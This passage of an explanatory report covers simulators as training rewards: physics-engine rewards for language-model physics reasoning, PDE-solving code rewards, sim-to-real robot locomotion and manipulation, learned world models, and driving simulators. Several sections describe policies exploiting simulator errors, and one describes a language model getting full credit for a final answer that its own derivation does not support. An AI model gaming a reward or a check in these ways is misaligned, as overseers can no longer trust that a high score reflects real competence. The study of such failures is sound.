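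The sample solutions fit this reading. In one question, a satellite's engine pushes it toward the Earth, at right angles to its motion. The untrained model subtracted the velocity added by the engine from the satellite's speed, while the trained model correctly combined the two as perpendicular velocities. In another question, about a comet's orbit, the untrained model used the right law but dropped a factor of ten in the arithmetic.

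One solution that the researchers present as correct has errors in its derivation. A small mass hits a pivoted bar, and the problem is to find the mass's velocity afterward. The trained model sets up the right equations but then gives the bar's rotation as 5.0 radians per second and the velocity as 5 − 1.33 × 5.0 ≈ 4.30 m/s. That expression equals −1.65. Solving the equations properly gives a rotation of about 7.0 radians per second and a rebound at 4.30 m/s, so the model picked the right option without deriving it, and a reward for the final number would have given it full credit.

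*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) raises this objection to final-answer rewards in general, since a model can reach a correct answer from wrong premises. It proposes one reward for how the model represents the physical situation and another for how it reasons from there. For the second reward, the model writes its reasoning as pseudocode, and a checker tests, among other things, whether the reasoning is consistent with physical invariants.

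### Does the skill extend beyond the simulator?

Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that the trained models can also solve problems outside the simulator's scope. Their evidence is one exam question about a rocket leaving a planet near a star. Qwen2.5-32B failed it in all eight attempts before training and solved it in four of eight afterward.

This is weak evidence. If training had made no difference and four of the sixteen attempts were going to succeed anyway, all four would be the trained model's about 4% of the time, and the researchers chose which question to show. More importantly, the simulator already included Newtonian gravity, a rocket taking off from a planet, and a solar system. No training scene combined a rocket, a planet and a star, so the model may well have learned to recombine familiar parts. That is useful, but it doesn't involve physics the simulator lacks.

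The improvement on mathematics problems is better evidence of transfer, though the skills that transferred were algebra and arithmetic. The trained model's success on an Olympiad question about gravitational waves, which MuJoCo doesn't simulate, is similar evidence. The question supplies the formula for the radiated power, and the model succeeded because it took a third derivative correctly.

### What "real" means in this case

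The paper calls its result "sim-to-real transfer." In robotics, that phrase means that a policy trained in a simulator works on a physical machine. Here, "real" refers to exam questions whose answer keys come from the same Newtonian mechanics that MuJoCo approximates.

Suppose two blocks of 1 and 2 kg hang from a string over a pulley. If a question says that the pulley has no mass, the blocks accelerate at 3.27 m/s². With a real pulley, a solid disc of half a kilogram, they would accelerate at 3.02 m/s², about 8% less. A model that predicted the laboratory result would fall outside the 5% tolerance and receive no reward. Rejecting its answer would be correct, because the question specified a massless pulley.

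An idealized word problem removes most of the reality gap by definition, so MuJoCo is a nearly exact verifier for such problems as long as its numerical errors stay small. Models that score higher on the MuJoCo questions also tend to score higher on the Olympiad ones, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But neither score involves checking answers against measurements. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that simulated training data may contain assumptions that don't hold in the real world.

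### A reward for solving equations accurately

Before settling on questions and answers, the Sim2Reason researchers had language models write simulation code, but the programs often didn't run or got the physics wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues, 2026) trains models in a closely related skill, writing programs that solve partial differential equations. These equations describe how a quantity varies over space and usually time, such as the depth of the water after a dam breaks. The model is given the equation in the prompt and has to come up with a method for solving it.

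The verifier runs the program on cases the model hasn't seen and compares the output with a hidden numerical solution. The reward has three factors:

reward = V × exp(−error / 0.05) × exp(−mismatch / 2)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The error is the distance between the program's solution and the hidden one, relative to the size of the hidden one. For the last factor, the verifier puts the program's solution back into the equation and measures how far the solution is from satisfying it. The hidden solution doesn't satisfy the equation exactly either, so the verifier does the same for that solution, and the mismatch is the relative difference between the two results.

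Sim2Reason's rule gives full reward to an answer that is off by 4.9% and none to one that is off by 5.1%. Here the second factor falls gradually, from 0.82 for an error of 1% to 0.37 for 5% and 0.02 for 20%. It equals the chance of passing a pass-or-fail check whose tolerance is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with a mean of 5%.

Cai and colleagues trained three models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to imitate example programs for eight families of equations, then trained them further with the reward. A program solved a test case if its error was at most 1%. The trained models solved 63%, 68% and 89% of cases in a single attempt, up from 6% or less before either stage of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that newer ones have since overtaken, solved 24%. On the hardest family, the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of an incompressible fluid,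 only the largest trained model succeeded, in 62% of single attempts.

The 7-billion-parameter model solved 58% of cases when the researchers rewarded it only for code that ran, and 71% when they added the accuracy factor. The mismatch factor didn't raise that score further, but it may help with unfamiliar equations. On ten equations absent from training, the model solved 57% of cases within eight attempts under the full reward and 33% without the mismatch factor, though the two runs may not be comparable. Transfer to new equations was uneven, as the model learned to solve the heat equation but still struggled with several others, including one for waves in shallow channels.

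The team also checked the example programs, in part by the method of manufactured solutions. They chose a formula, worked out what extra term would make it an exact solution, and tested whether the program recovered it. For fluid seeping through porous rock, halving the grid spacing cut the error to a quarter, from 0.00112 to 0.00028, as theory predicts for the numerical method used.

Engineers would call all of this verification, not validation. For example, the dam-break equations in the training set omit friction with the ground, which slows real floodwater. A program that solves these equations perfectly still earns the full reward. Adding friction would make the program more realistic, but it would lose reward because its results would differ more from the hidden solution.

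### Images, videos and wooden blocks

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have to work out the physical situation from the images. In *Synthetic Physics as Supervision*, Swastik R and Natesha B V (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B on 14,597 simulated scenes. Their *PhysSim VLM Dataset* includes colliding objects, piles that may topple, projectiles and flowing liquids. In a typical example, the model is given 0.6 seconds of video and has to predict when two objects will collide. In the simulator, they collide at 0.78 seconds.

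Learning to imitate answers taken from the simulator raised the model's accuracy on PhysBench, a test of physical understanding with 9,786 questions, from 40.7% to 47.6%. With that many questions, luck is not a plausible explanation. A later stage of reinforcement learning increased the gain only from 6.9 points to 7.0, so almost none of it came from a reward. In Sim2Reason, by contrast, imitating 200,000 worked solutions from stronger language models lowered Qwen2.5-32B's Olympiad score from 19.8% to 15.9%.

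In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn more general physics from trial and error than from imitation. They showed an 8-billion-parameter model images of simulated towers of two to four blocks. In one task, the model had to slide a displaced top block back into place. It earned up to 20 points for a stable tower, and fewer the farther the block was from the center. After training on 10,000 images, it averaged 19.999 points on new ones.

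The researchers then tested the same model on nearly the same task, but with the misplaced block on the floor beside the tower, so it had farther to move. The model's average fell to −0.15. It did somewhat better at judging whether a tower with a displaced top block was stable, getting 79% right when guessing would get 50%. Models trained by imitation did about as well on the practiced tasks and were no more reliable on new ones. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model had learned "task-specific shortcuts."

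These experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters and mostly involved one task and one move at a time. The wider variety of scenes might explain why training helped more on PhysBench, but neither study tests this directly. In one small trial, an older model practiced two of the tower tasks, one after the other, and kept both skills, but it failed at a third task that combined them.

The tower study also tested models on 100 photographs of real wooden towers, some stable and some not. The best model trained by trial and error scored 94% on simulated towers but 60% on the photographs, which was below the human average.

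A physics engine's reward can teach a model to work out what follows from a situation once someone has chosen the laws, the parameters and what to leave out. It doesn't test whether those choices suit a particular object. Someone with a real pulley and hanging blocks has to decide whether the pulley's mass matters, and can check that decision by timing the blocks as they fall.

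## Robots that learn to walk in simulation

In 2025 the startup Figure trained a humanoid robot's walking policy entirely in a physics simulator. Figure said that the policy worked on a real robot "with no tweaks or changes" and that it had collected "years worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours." Lee (2026) quotes both claims in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. Such success is no longer unusual. Aljalbout and colleagues credit simulators that run thousands of robots at once with the success of four-legged robots that cross rough ground and, more recently, of two-legged robots. Training in simulation also played a key role in developing drones that beat human champions at racing.

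None of these simulators was an exact copy of the world. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact copy is unachievable, and also unnecessary because a policy can succeed on the real robot if it tolerates the differences. Engineers correct the simulator where they can measure its errors and train the policy to tolerate the rest.

### Measuring the robot

System identification means finding the parameters that make a simulator behave like one particular robot. An engineer sends the robot a series of commands and records how its joints respond. The engineer then sends the same commands to the simulated robot and adjusts friction, masses and delays until the two responses agree as closely as possible. Finally, the engineer checks how good the match is against a recording that was not used in the adjustment.

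Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, gives a small worked example. Singh built a MuJoCo model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints, and fitted it to recordings of the robot walking. (The recordings came from another simulator, but the steps would be the same for a real machine.) For the motors, Singh fitted a simple formula to the recorded torques:

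torque = 82.6 × (commanded angle − actual angle) − 4.93 × joint speed

Angles are in radians, torque is in newton-meters, and the delay is fixed at 20 milliseconds. A resting joint that is 0.1 radians (about 6°) from its target therefore receives a torque of about 8.3 newton-meters. The formula accounted for 93% of the variation in the recorded torques. Singh then tried 108 combinations of four other constants, including ground friction, and froze the chosen values before testing the model on new recordings.

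When Singh replayed recorded commands in this simulator, it predicted the robot's state well for about half a second. After two seconds, its predictions were worse than assuming the robot's state had not changed. But when Singh let an existing walking policy control the simulated robot, the robot fell in only 1 of 80 episodes and followed the requested speed about as accurately as it had in the recording.

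Unlike a replay of recorded commands, a walking policy uses feedback. A replay sends the next command regardless of the robot's state, so small errors accumulate, much as the simulation lemma describes. The policy reads the state 50 times a second and corrects for errors, including those the simulator introduced.

### Learning a model of the motors

Most simulators assume that a motor delivers the requested torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command. Aljalbout and colleagues list many ways in which real motors differ. Real motors respond with a lag, their gears have some play, and the manufacturer's firmware filters and limits commands in ways that outsiders often can't inspect. A policy that depends on precise timing can become unstable on such hardware.

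Engineers can train a small neural network to reproduce this behavior. They move the real robot's joints and record each motor's torque, along with the commands, joint angles and speeds of the preceding moments. The network learns to predict the torque from that recent history. During policy training, the network takes in the policy's command and outputs a predicted torque, which the physics engine uses to compute how the robot moves. This gives the simulated motor roughly the right lag and play without anyone writing equations for them. Isaac Lab, the simulator that produced Singh's recordings, uses such a network for ANYmal D. Singh couldn't obtain that network and used the simple formula instead.

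The same approach can correct other parts of a simulator. Researchers train a network on the difference between the simulator's prediction and the measured result, then add the network's output to later predictions. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work that applied this method to the air forces on fast drones and to a soft arm driven by air pressure. The correction is reliable only for motions like those in the recordings.

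### Randomizing what remains

Some properties can't be pinned down in advance because they change from one floor or battery charge to the next. Developers handle these by domain randomization. At the start of each simulated episode, the program draws the friction, the robot's mass, the motor delay and other properties from chosen ranges. The policy isn't told the values, and training maximizes its average reward over all the draws:

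maximize over policies, the average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

Here ξ stands for one set of drawn values and J(π, ξ) is the total reward that policy π earns under them.

Suppose a long-striding gait earns 100 if the friction coefficient is at least 0.75 but falls and earns nothing below that, while a cautious gait earns 80 everywhere. Training in a simulator with friction fixed at 0.8 will favor the long stride, and the robot will fall on a real floor with friction 0.6. If the simulator instead draws friction uniformly between 0.4 and 1.0, the long stride succeeds in only 42% of episodes and earns an average of 42, so training favors the cautious gait. Varying the friction makes the simulator's error differ between episodes, so a policy can't exploit it as it could when the error was constant.

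The cautious gait is slower than necessary on a good floor. A policy with a memory of recent steps can recover part of the lost speed by detecting, for example, that its feet are slipping. Randomization also can't add physics that the simulator lacks, so no choice of friction will make a rigid simulated foot sink into sand.

Aljalbout and colleagues recommend that developers still test the trained policy on the real robot, then adjust the simulator's parameters based on the results and train again.

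### Why hammering is harder than walking

The same methods have worked less well for hands and tools. Lee relays an explanation from Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, that "the floor doesn't do anything." The floor stays still whatever the robot does, so a simulator only has to compute how the floor pushes back on the feet. But a hammer moves and turns in the hand, and each small slip changes how the next blow lands.

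Deepak Pathak, a Sim2Reason researcher and head of the robotics company Skild AI, made a similar point about a video of a robot skipping down a sidewalk: "Apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything" (Fortune, 2025). His point works best for firm, even ground, and Fortune lists stairs among the things many robots still struggle with.

A rough calculation shows how a small error in simulated friction can make a robot drop an object. Two fingers hold a half-kilogram hammer, which weighs 4.9 newtons, by pressing on it from either side. Friction can support a weight of at most 2μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force of each finger. If the simulator sets μ to 0.8, a policy that presses with 3.5 newtons can hold up to 5.6 newtons and earns its reward. If the real handle has a μ of 0.6, the same grip can hold only 4.2 newtons and the hammer falls. Randomizing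 friction in the simulator would teach the policy to squeeze harder, which works for a hammer but could break an egg.

A walking robot can often recover from a small slip with its next step, but a robot that drops its hammer usually can't recover, and it may not even detect that the handle has begun to turn.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid hammer, but a rope can bend differently at every point along its length. Lee's other examples are a balloon and a half-full glass of wine, and he thinks nobody can yet simulate such objects well enough to train a robot on them. He expects most economically valuable robot work to resemble hammering more than walking.

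Simulating rigid objects can be manageable, with effort. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to control a five-fingered robot hand. The project took 16 people, 16 tracking cameras, and careful work on the rewards, timing and simulation.

### A simulator learned from recordings

Developers can also replace the physics engine with a learned simulator fitted to recordings of the robot. Li, Krause and Hutter did this for ANYmal D in *Offline Robotic World Model* (2025). Their network takes the robot's last 32 states and commands, about 0.64 seconds of motion, and predicts the next state. It then uses that prediction as the newest state and predicts again. The policy trains on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

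To keep the policy from exploiting the network's errors, Li and colleagues gave the network five separate outputs, each making its own prediction. Where the recordings contain many similar examples, the five should agree. Where there are few, they tend to differ, and the policy loses reward:

reward used in training = task reward − λ × disagreement

The weight λ sets how cautious the policy has to be. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards inside the learned simulator, but outside it they collided with things or couldn't walk. With λ at 2 or above, they stood still or barely moved, because almost any substantial progress led to states on which the five outputs disagreed. A value of 1 worked well. Someone choosing λ by the reward in the learned simulator could easily have picked a value that failed, so choosing it correctly still requires a test outside that simulator.

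Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about one hour of data from the real robot, without any physics engine, and ran it on the hardware. The data came from an expert controller and contained no falls or collisions. Li's group attributes the success partly to the data's narrow range. The network only had to be accurate for ordinary walking, and the penalty kept the policy from doing much else.

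They support the hardware result with a video. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a robot video may show the one success in 100 attempts. This is a general caution, not a finding about this robot, but a video establishes less than a count of falls would.

### What an audit of that simulator found

Singh audited the model that Li and colleagues had released, along with new versions that Singh trained. The release included one recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking, in which the robot never falls. Before training anything, Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs and gradients exactly matched those of the released code.

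In a pilot study, Singh trained policies in three rebuilt simulators. Each simulator had a single output, so there was no disagreement penalty. At most 0.2% of 512 episodes in these simulators ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes in the MuJoCo model of the robot. A policy trained in the released simulator earned a lower reward in training than these policies did, but fell in only 10% of its test episodes.

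The networks had no examples of falls to learn from, which explains much of this. Even when Singh supplied the true states leading up to a fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The policies had also drifted into motions 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the expert policy's. The simulators were accurate on new recordings of normal walking, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

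#### Disagreement as a measure of error

Singh also tested whether disagreement between the five outputs is a good guide to error. In the released model, larger disagreement went with larger error, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

The spread of the five predictions was far too small. If it were an accurate standard deviation for bell-curve errors, 68% of outcomes would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. After 100 steps, only 4.6% did. To cover 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps. A larger λ could compensate for a constant factor, but not for one that grows. A λ that gives the right penalty for errors at the first step gives only about a fifth of the right penalty at the hundredth.

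Part of the cause is that the five outputs share 89% of their parameters and the program feeds their average prediction back to all of them at every step, which erases the differences that had begun to build up. When Singh let each output continue from its own predictions, coverage after 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

Each output also predicts its own level of random noise, but training pushes that number to zero. The training procedure draws a random prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ and compares it with the true value y. The average squared error is

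(μ − y)² + σ²

For any data, this is smallest when σ is 0. The released method doesn't use this second estimate in its penalty, so the flaw does no direct harm there, but it would mislead a developer who read σ as a measure of the robot's randomness.

The penalty can also stop a policy from learning to walk. Singh trained a new five-output simulator on 6 million steps from the MuJoCo model, and its outputs disagreed more than the released model's did. As a policy trained in this simulator, its average episode length fell from 228 steps to 1. Suppose a step of walking earns 1 point and incurs 1.5 points in penalties. Each further step then lowers the total by half a point, so the best policy is to end the episode at once, as the trained policy did.

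#### Better predictions, worse walking

More data made the new simulators more accurate but did not make them useful. For the comparison below, Singh measured each simulator's prediction error and then ran the trusted expert policy inside it. That policy rarely falls in MuJoCo, so frequent falls in a learned simulator suggest that the simulator is faulty. The last column compares the policy's reward for following commands in each simulator with its reward in MuJoCo.

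| Simulator | Error, 1 step | Error, 100 steps | Error, 368 steps | Expert policy falls | Tracking reward vs. MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.122 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% | 87% |
| New, 6 million steps, longer training | 0.087 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% | 47% |
| New, 10,000 steps | 0.130 | 0.432 | 8.321 | 53% | 35% |

Over the full two seconds that policy training uses, the simulator in the middle row predicted the MuJoCo robot better than the released model did. But a policy known to walk well fell in 39% of its episodes in that simulator. Singh attributes part of the trouble with the new simulators to two training mistakes: the loss gave some parts of the robot's state too little weight, and training covered only a fraction of the data.

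Singh therefore went back to the released model and trained 18 copies of it a little further on data from the MuJoCo robot. To judge each copy, Singh trained two or three policies in it and scored how closely they followed the requested speed and direction in MuJoCo, counting every moment after a fall as zero. The expert policy scores 0.94, standing still scores 0.07, and policies trained in the unmodified model score about 0.6.

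All 18 copies of the simulator predicted the robot's motion one and eight steps ahead better than the original did, but only two were more accurate at 100 steps. In 13 of the copies, most of the policies scored below 0.15, which Singh counted as failure. Twenty small updates at the original learning rate were enough to ruin the simulator for training. A developer who picked the three copies with the lowest error at either one or eight steps would have picked three failures.

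Running the expert policy inside each copy was a better test. Two measures from that test, the reward for following commands and the disagreement between the outputs, had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84 with the walking scores of the simulators' policies. Both measures may only reflect how much each copy differed from the original. The test also requires a policy that already walks, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

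The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh did it alone on a 2017 laptop. The tests used a second simulator instead of hardware, so they show only that success in one simulator didn't carry over to another. Singh's main preregistered comparisons, which tested which accuracy checks best predict walking, were inconclusive. Training was also short, and even the policies from the released model fell in 37% of episodes in the longer study.

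These results don't contradict the hardware success that Li and colleagues report. Li's team had about 180,000 recorded steps from the real robot, while Singh's rebuilt simulators had about 8,000. Li's team also trained its policy with a penalty that Singh's pilot lacked. But the audit does show that a learned simulator's accuracy on normal walking reveals little about the rewards it will give to a policy that is still learning.

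### Rebuilt scenes or real robots?

Robotics companies disagree about how robots should get their practice at manipulation. Figure, whose robot learned to walk in simulation, has committed a billion dollars to collecting real-world training data. Koetsier (2026), in *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars*, contrasts that plan with a much smaller investment in the opposite view.

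One source of real data is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records it. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day having a robot pour the same cup of coffee. Robots can also practice by themselves. Zhou and colleagues describe a project in which seven robots made 580,000 real grasps, and the trained policy then succeeded in 96% of its test grasps. Because the project used no simulator, the policy had no simulator error to exploit. Lee expects methods like these to be much slower and more expensive than simulation, so he doubts that general-purpose robots will be ready for wide commercial use within a few years.

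In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicts that robots will follow the path of language models, first imitating large amounts of human data and then becoming reliable through reinforcement learning. Vedder thinks the second stage needs a simulator because people can't correct a robot by hand for every new task, and that the best candidate is a conventional simulator built from reconstructions of real scenes.

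The comparison with language models is weak in one respect, because reinforcement learning improved them most in mathematics and programming, which, as Lee notes, have very small reality gaps. Whether it can bring similar gains in robot manipulation depends on how accurate the rebuilt simulators can be.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes the most confident case for robot simulators. World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional scenes, had just acquired SceniX, a company that makes such simulators. Its system records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, then reconstructs them as an interactive simulation. It then varies the lighting, clutter, object positions, physics and camera angles to produce many versions for policies to train in. In one check, a simulated and a real two-armed robot performed the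 same sequence of actions to pack a box, and the objects moved in closely matching ways.

According to World Labs, policies trained this way learned complex manipulation with no real-world training data and then ran for hours on physical robots. The simulator itself was built from recordings of the real task, so "no real-world training data" describes only the policies.

The quality of that reconstruction depends on what the recordings capture. Aljalbout and colleagues report that current methods reproduce how a scene looks very effectively, but methods for inferring from video how objects move and hinge still leave a considerable gap. Weight and friction are harder to recover from images, since a full box can look like an empty one. World Labs acknowledges that these properties are uncertain and that cables and packaging bend in ways simple models don't capture.

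Even perfect physics would not close the whole gap between simulation and reality. Zhou and colleagues built a rig in which an AI watches a video game through a camera and plays it through an emulated keyboard. The game is a program, so its rules were the same in simulation and on the rig, and only the camera image and the timing of the controls differed. The performance of an agent trained in simulation still fell by 1,160% on the rig, on a scale where human play is 100%. An agent trained on the rig reached about 49% of the human level after 10 million steps.

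World Labs also reports that tests in its simulators predict which of several manipulation policies will do better on real hardware, and where they will fail. This is a claim about relative performance, which a correlation would measure, but the correlation can be high even when the reality gap is large. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated trials but in 50%, 40% and 30% of real ones, the correlation is 1, yet every policy's success rate is 40 percentage points lower on real hardware. Such a simulator would be good enough to choose among the three, but not to decide whether any of them is ready to work in a warehouse. Further training could also break the correlation by producing a fourth policy that scores 95% in simulation by exploiting a simulator error the other three never triggered.

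## Driving simulators and the behaviour of other road users

Unlike the floor under a walking robot, other drivers react to what a self-driving car does. They brake when it cuts in, or speed up to close the gap. A driving simulator therefore has to compute how people behave as well as how cars move.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, describes two ways this can mislead a developer. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real road creates false confidence, because it hides failures. One that produces failures that wouldn't occur on the road creates false alarms. In testing, a false alarm wastes engineers' time. In training it can do more harm, because the policy changes its driving to avoid the false failure. Of the 235 studies, 105 address what the car's sensors detect, and only 36 specifically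 address how other road users behave.

### Replayed traffic

An easy way to add traffic to a simulated road is to replay a recorded drive, much as market replay reuses a past trading day. The policy controls the car that made the recording, and all other road users follow their recorded paths. This is realistic as long as the policy drives much as the human did.

Suppose that in the recording a car drove at a steady 15 m/s (54 km/h), with another car 20 meters behind it at the same speed. In the simulator, the policy brakes at 5 m/s² because a pedestrian seems about to step off the curb. The driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording, so the replayed car continues at 15 m/s. After t seconds the gap between the cars, in meters, is

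20 − 2.5t²

The gap reaches zero after 2.8 seconds, just before the policy's car would have stopped, and the simulator records a collision. A real driver behind it who reacted after one second and then braked equally hard would have needed 37.5 meters to stop. The policy's car needs 22.5 meters, so the two cars would have stopped 5 meters apart.

*CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng et al., 2026) calls this the "ghost effect." A policy that loses reward when it is hit from behind may learn not to brake for pedestrians. If the developers stop counting these collisions, the policy can cut in front of other cars without losing reward. Replay can also make the policy's task too easy. A recorded driver who slowed to let the original car merge will slow at the same moment however badly the policy merges.

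One remedy is to program the other cars to follow rules. A common rule, the intelligent driver model, sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car in front and how fast that gap is closing. A car that follows this model would have braked in the example. But real drivers are sometimes distracted, and a policy trained among cars that always brake in time may learn that it can pull out in front of any car.

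Developers can also fit a neural network to recorded traffic. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) compares such networks with SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator. SUMO's traffic stays stable and orderly over long simulations, while the networks' traffic is more realistic over short ones.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, runs a public contest for models that learn to simulate traffic. A model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and generates the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users. Its score measures how closely their motion, interactions and positions on the road resemble the recordings. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists some of the scores: 0.40 for traffic that keeps its current velocity, 0.70 for Waymo's own SceneDiffuser, 0.79 for the best model listed, and 0.83 for the recorded traffic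 itself.

In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) ask whether measures like this one also identify simulators that are good for training, and they propose additional measures. Their doubt is reasonable because a policy in training makes many strange maneuvers that the recordings don't contain.

### Game engines, rebuilt scenes and generated video

CARLA, the simulator that appears most often in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, is built on a video game engine. It computes the car's motion, draws what the cameras would record and moves the other road users according to rules. Developers can stage any situation they have the objects for, but the stock of objects is limited and the images look artificial.

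*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how much driving policies depend on that stock, using 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one has a single unfamiliar change, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. Across seven trained policies, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, a policy that received the exact position of every object still drove on in many cases, and its combined score fell by 69.5%. In another test, a wall stood across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest policies scored near 100 on the ordinary version of that route and 0 with the wall.

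These policies had learned patterns in CARLA instead of a general rule about obstacles. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested them only in simulation and do not argue that the results carry over directly to real roads.

CARLA can also supply information that no real car would have. Many policies learn by imitating a driving program that reads the simulator's exact state, so the demonstrations can include braking for a pedestrian whom the car's cameras can't see. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) limited that program to what the sensors could plausibly detect and made it more cautious where sensor data would be uncertain. A policy trained on the new demonstrations scored 34.1 out of 100 on a set of long CARLA routes, up from 22.5, even though the program itself drove no better.

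A policy trained in CARLA can work on a real vehicle. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) transferred one to a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin. In CARLA, the policy had received a clean overhead map of its surroundings. On the van, a separate program built a similar map from one forward-facing camera, and another converted the policy's commands into steering and acceleration that suited the van. After about 30 minutes of calibration, and with no real-world training data, the van followed a car, avoided an obstacle and obeyed a stop sign. Huang's team calls this a proof of concept. The test shows that transfer is possible in those three situations, but it doesn't measure how often the policy would fail in traffic.

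To get more realistic images, developers reconstruct real scenes from a car's sensor recordings and then draw them from new positions. The farther the simulated car strays from the recorded route, the more the program must fill in surfaces that no sensor recorded. Reconstruction also doesn't determine what other drivers would have done had the car driven differently, so many of these simulators still replay their recorded movements.

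Generative world models are learned simulators that produce the video itself. Yan and colleagues point out that many of them receive the future positions of all surrounding vehicles as input, so, as in replay, those vehicles don't react to the policy's car. Others predict the scene from the car's own actions but sometimes ignore them. CausalDrive starts from one image, the path of the policy's car and a short text about how people drive. With the same image and path, changing the text can make the other drivers yield or rush. A developer can test a policy against both reactions, but needs another source to learn how often real drivers yield or rush.

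In February 2026 Waymo announced its own world model, which adapts Google DeepMind's scene generator Genie 3 to produce camera data and matching data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant on the road, which its cars would almost never have recorded.

One way to check such a simulator is to have people rate its videos. For *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), 15 people compared and rated its videos of 60 driving scenarios, with physical realism as one of the criteria. Its training had also used rewards from a vision-language model that judged whether the physics looked plausible. People can spot a car that changes color or passes through a wall, but they are unlikely to notice that cars stop 10% too quickly. That error would matter a great deal for a policy learning how closely it can follow other cars.

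### How a driving reward is assembled

A driving reward usually combines several measurements. It subtracts points for collisions and near-collisions, for leaving the lane or the road, and for hard acceleration or sharp turns, which passengers find uncomfortable. It also has to reward progress, because a parked car scores well on the other measurements.

CARLA's standard driving score, which researchers use mainly for comparing policies, is a product:

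driving score = share of route completed × infraction score

The infraction score starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed factor with each violation. Suppose a collision multiplies it by 0.6, and a poor policy has one collision per kilometer on a 10-kilometer route. If the car finishes, it scores 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 points out of 100. If it stops for good after 2 kilometers, it scores 20% × 0.36, or 7.2 points, which is twelve times higher. Shorter routes weaken the incentive to stop early, and Nguyen and colleagues use one set of routes only about 150 meters long.

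Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-2*, built their reward for training. At every step of a simulated drive, a program computes the time to collision T, which is how long it would take the car to hit something on its current course. If there is no collision within a limit T_max, the program sets T to that limit. The safety reward depends only on the worst moment of the drive:

safety reward = the smallest value of T − T_max

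An average would let a policy make up for one near-collision with many uneventful seconds. The progress reward uses ρ, the distance covered relative to a human driver's recorded path:

progress reward = 1 + min(ρ − 1.05, 0) + min(1.10 − ρ, 0)

This value is 1 if the car travels 5% to 10% farther than the human did and decreases outside that range, so a policy gains nothing by racing.

The balance between the two parts matters. Suppose T_max is 4 seconds and a developer simply adds the rewards together. A car that makes ideal progress but once comes within 2.5 seconds of a collision gets −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. A car that never moves, in a spot where nothing would hit it, gets a higher score of 0 − 0.05 = −0.05.

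Gao's team saw a milder form of this trade-off. Their system has one network that proposes paths and another that chooses among them. When they used the simulator's feedback to adjust only the first network, the share of dangerous test scenes that ended in a collision fell from 53.3% to 28.7%. But in a separate set of tests, the share of drives that covered the full expected distance fell from 51.6% to 39.1%. The complete method, which trained both networks on a mixture of safety and progress scenes, lowered the collision rate to 23.4% and raised the share of full-distance drives to 73.6%.

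The tests used replayed traffic, which doesn't react to the policy's car, so some of the remaining collisions may be ones that real drivers would have avoided. The researchers judged the policy's car to be at fault in 9.2% of the dangerous scenes, well under half of those that ended in a collision.

### Simulated drivers that stalled

Lu and colleagues found a clear case of a score that rose because cars slowed down. They were building simulated traffic that an engineer can control, for example by asking for more cautious drivers. They trained a network on Waymo's recordings to learn how each road user moved and how that movement scored on safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. An engineer could then request a high score on one of these four scales, and the network would generate movement to match.

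Each score was a negative sum of penalties, and the speed score penalized fast driving and fast turning. When the researchers requested a high value for the speed score from an early version of the network, the score rose by 51.3 points. It rose by only 8.15 points with the final version, so by this measure the early version was about six times as responsive.

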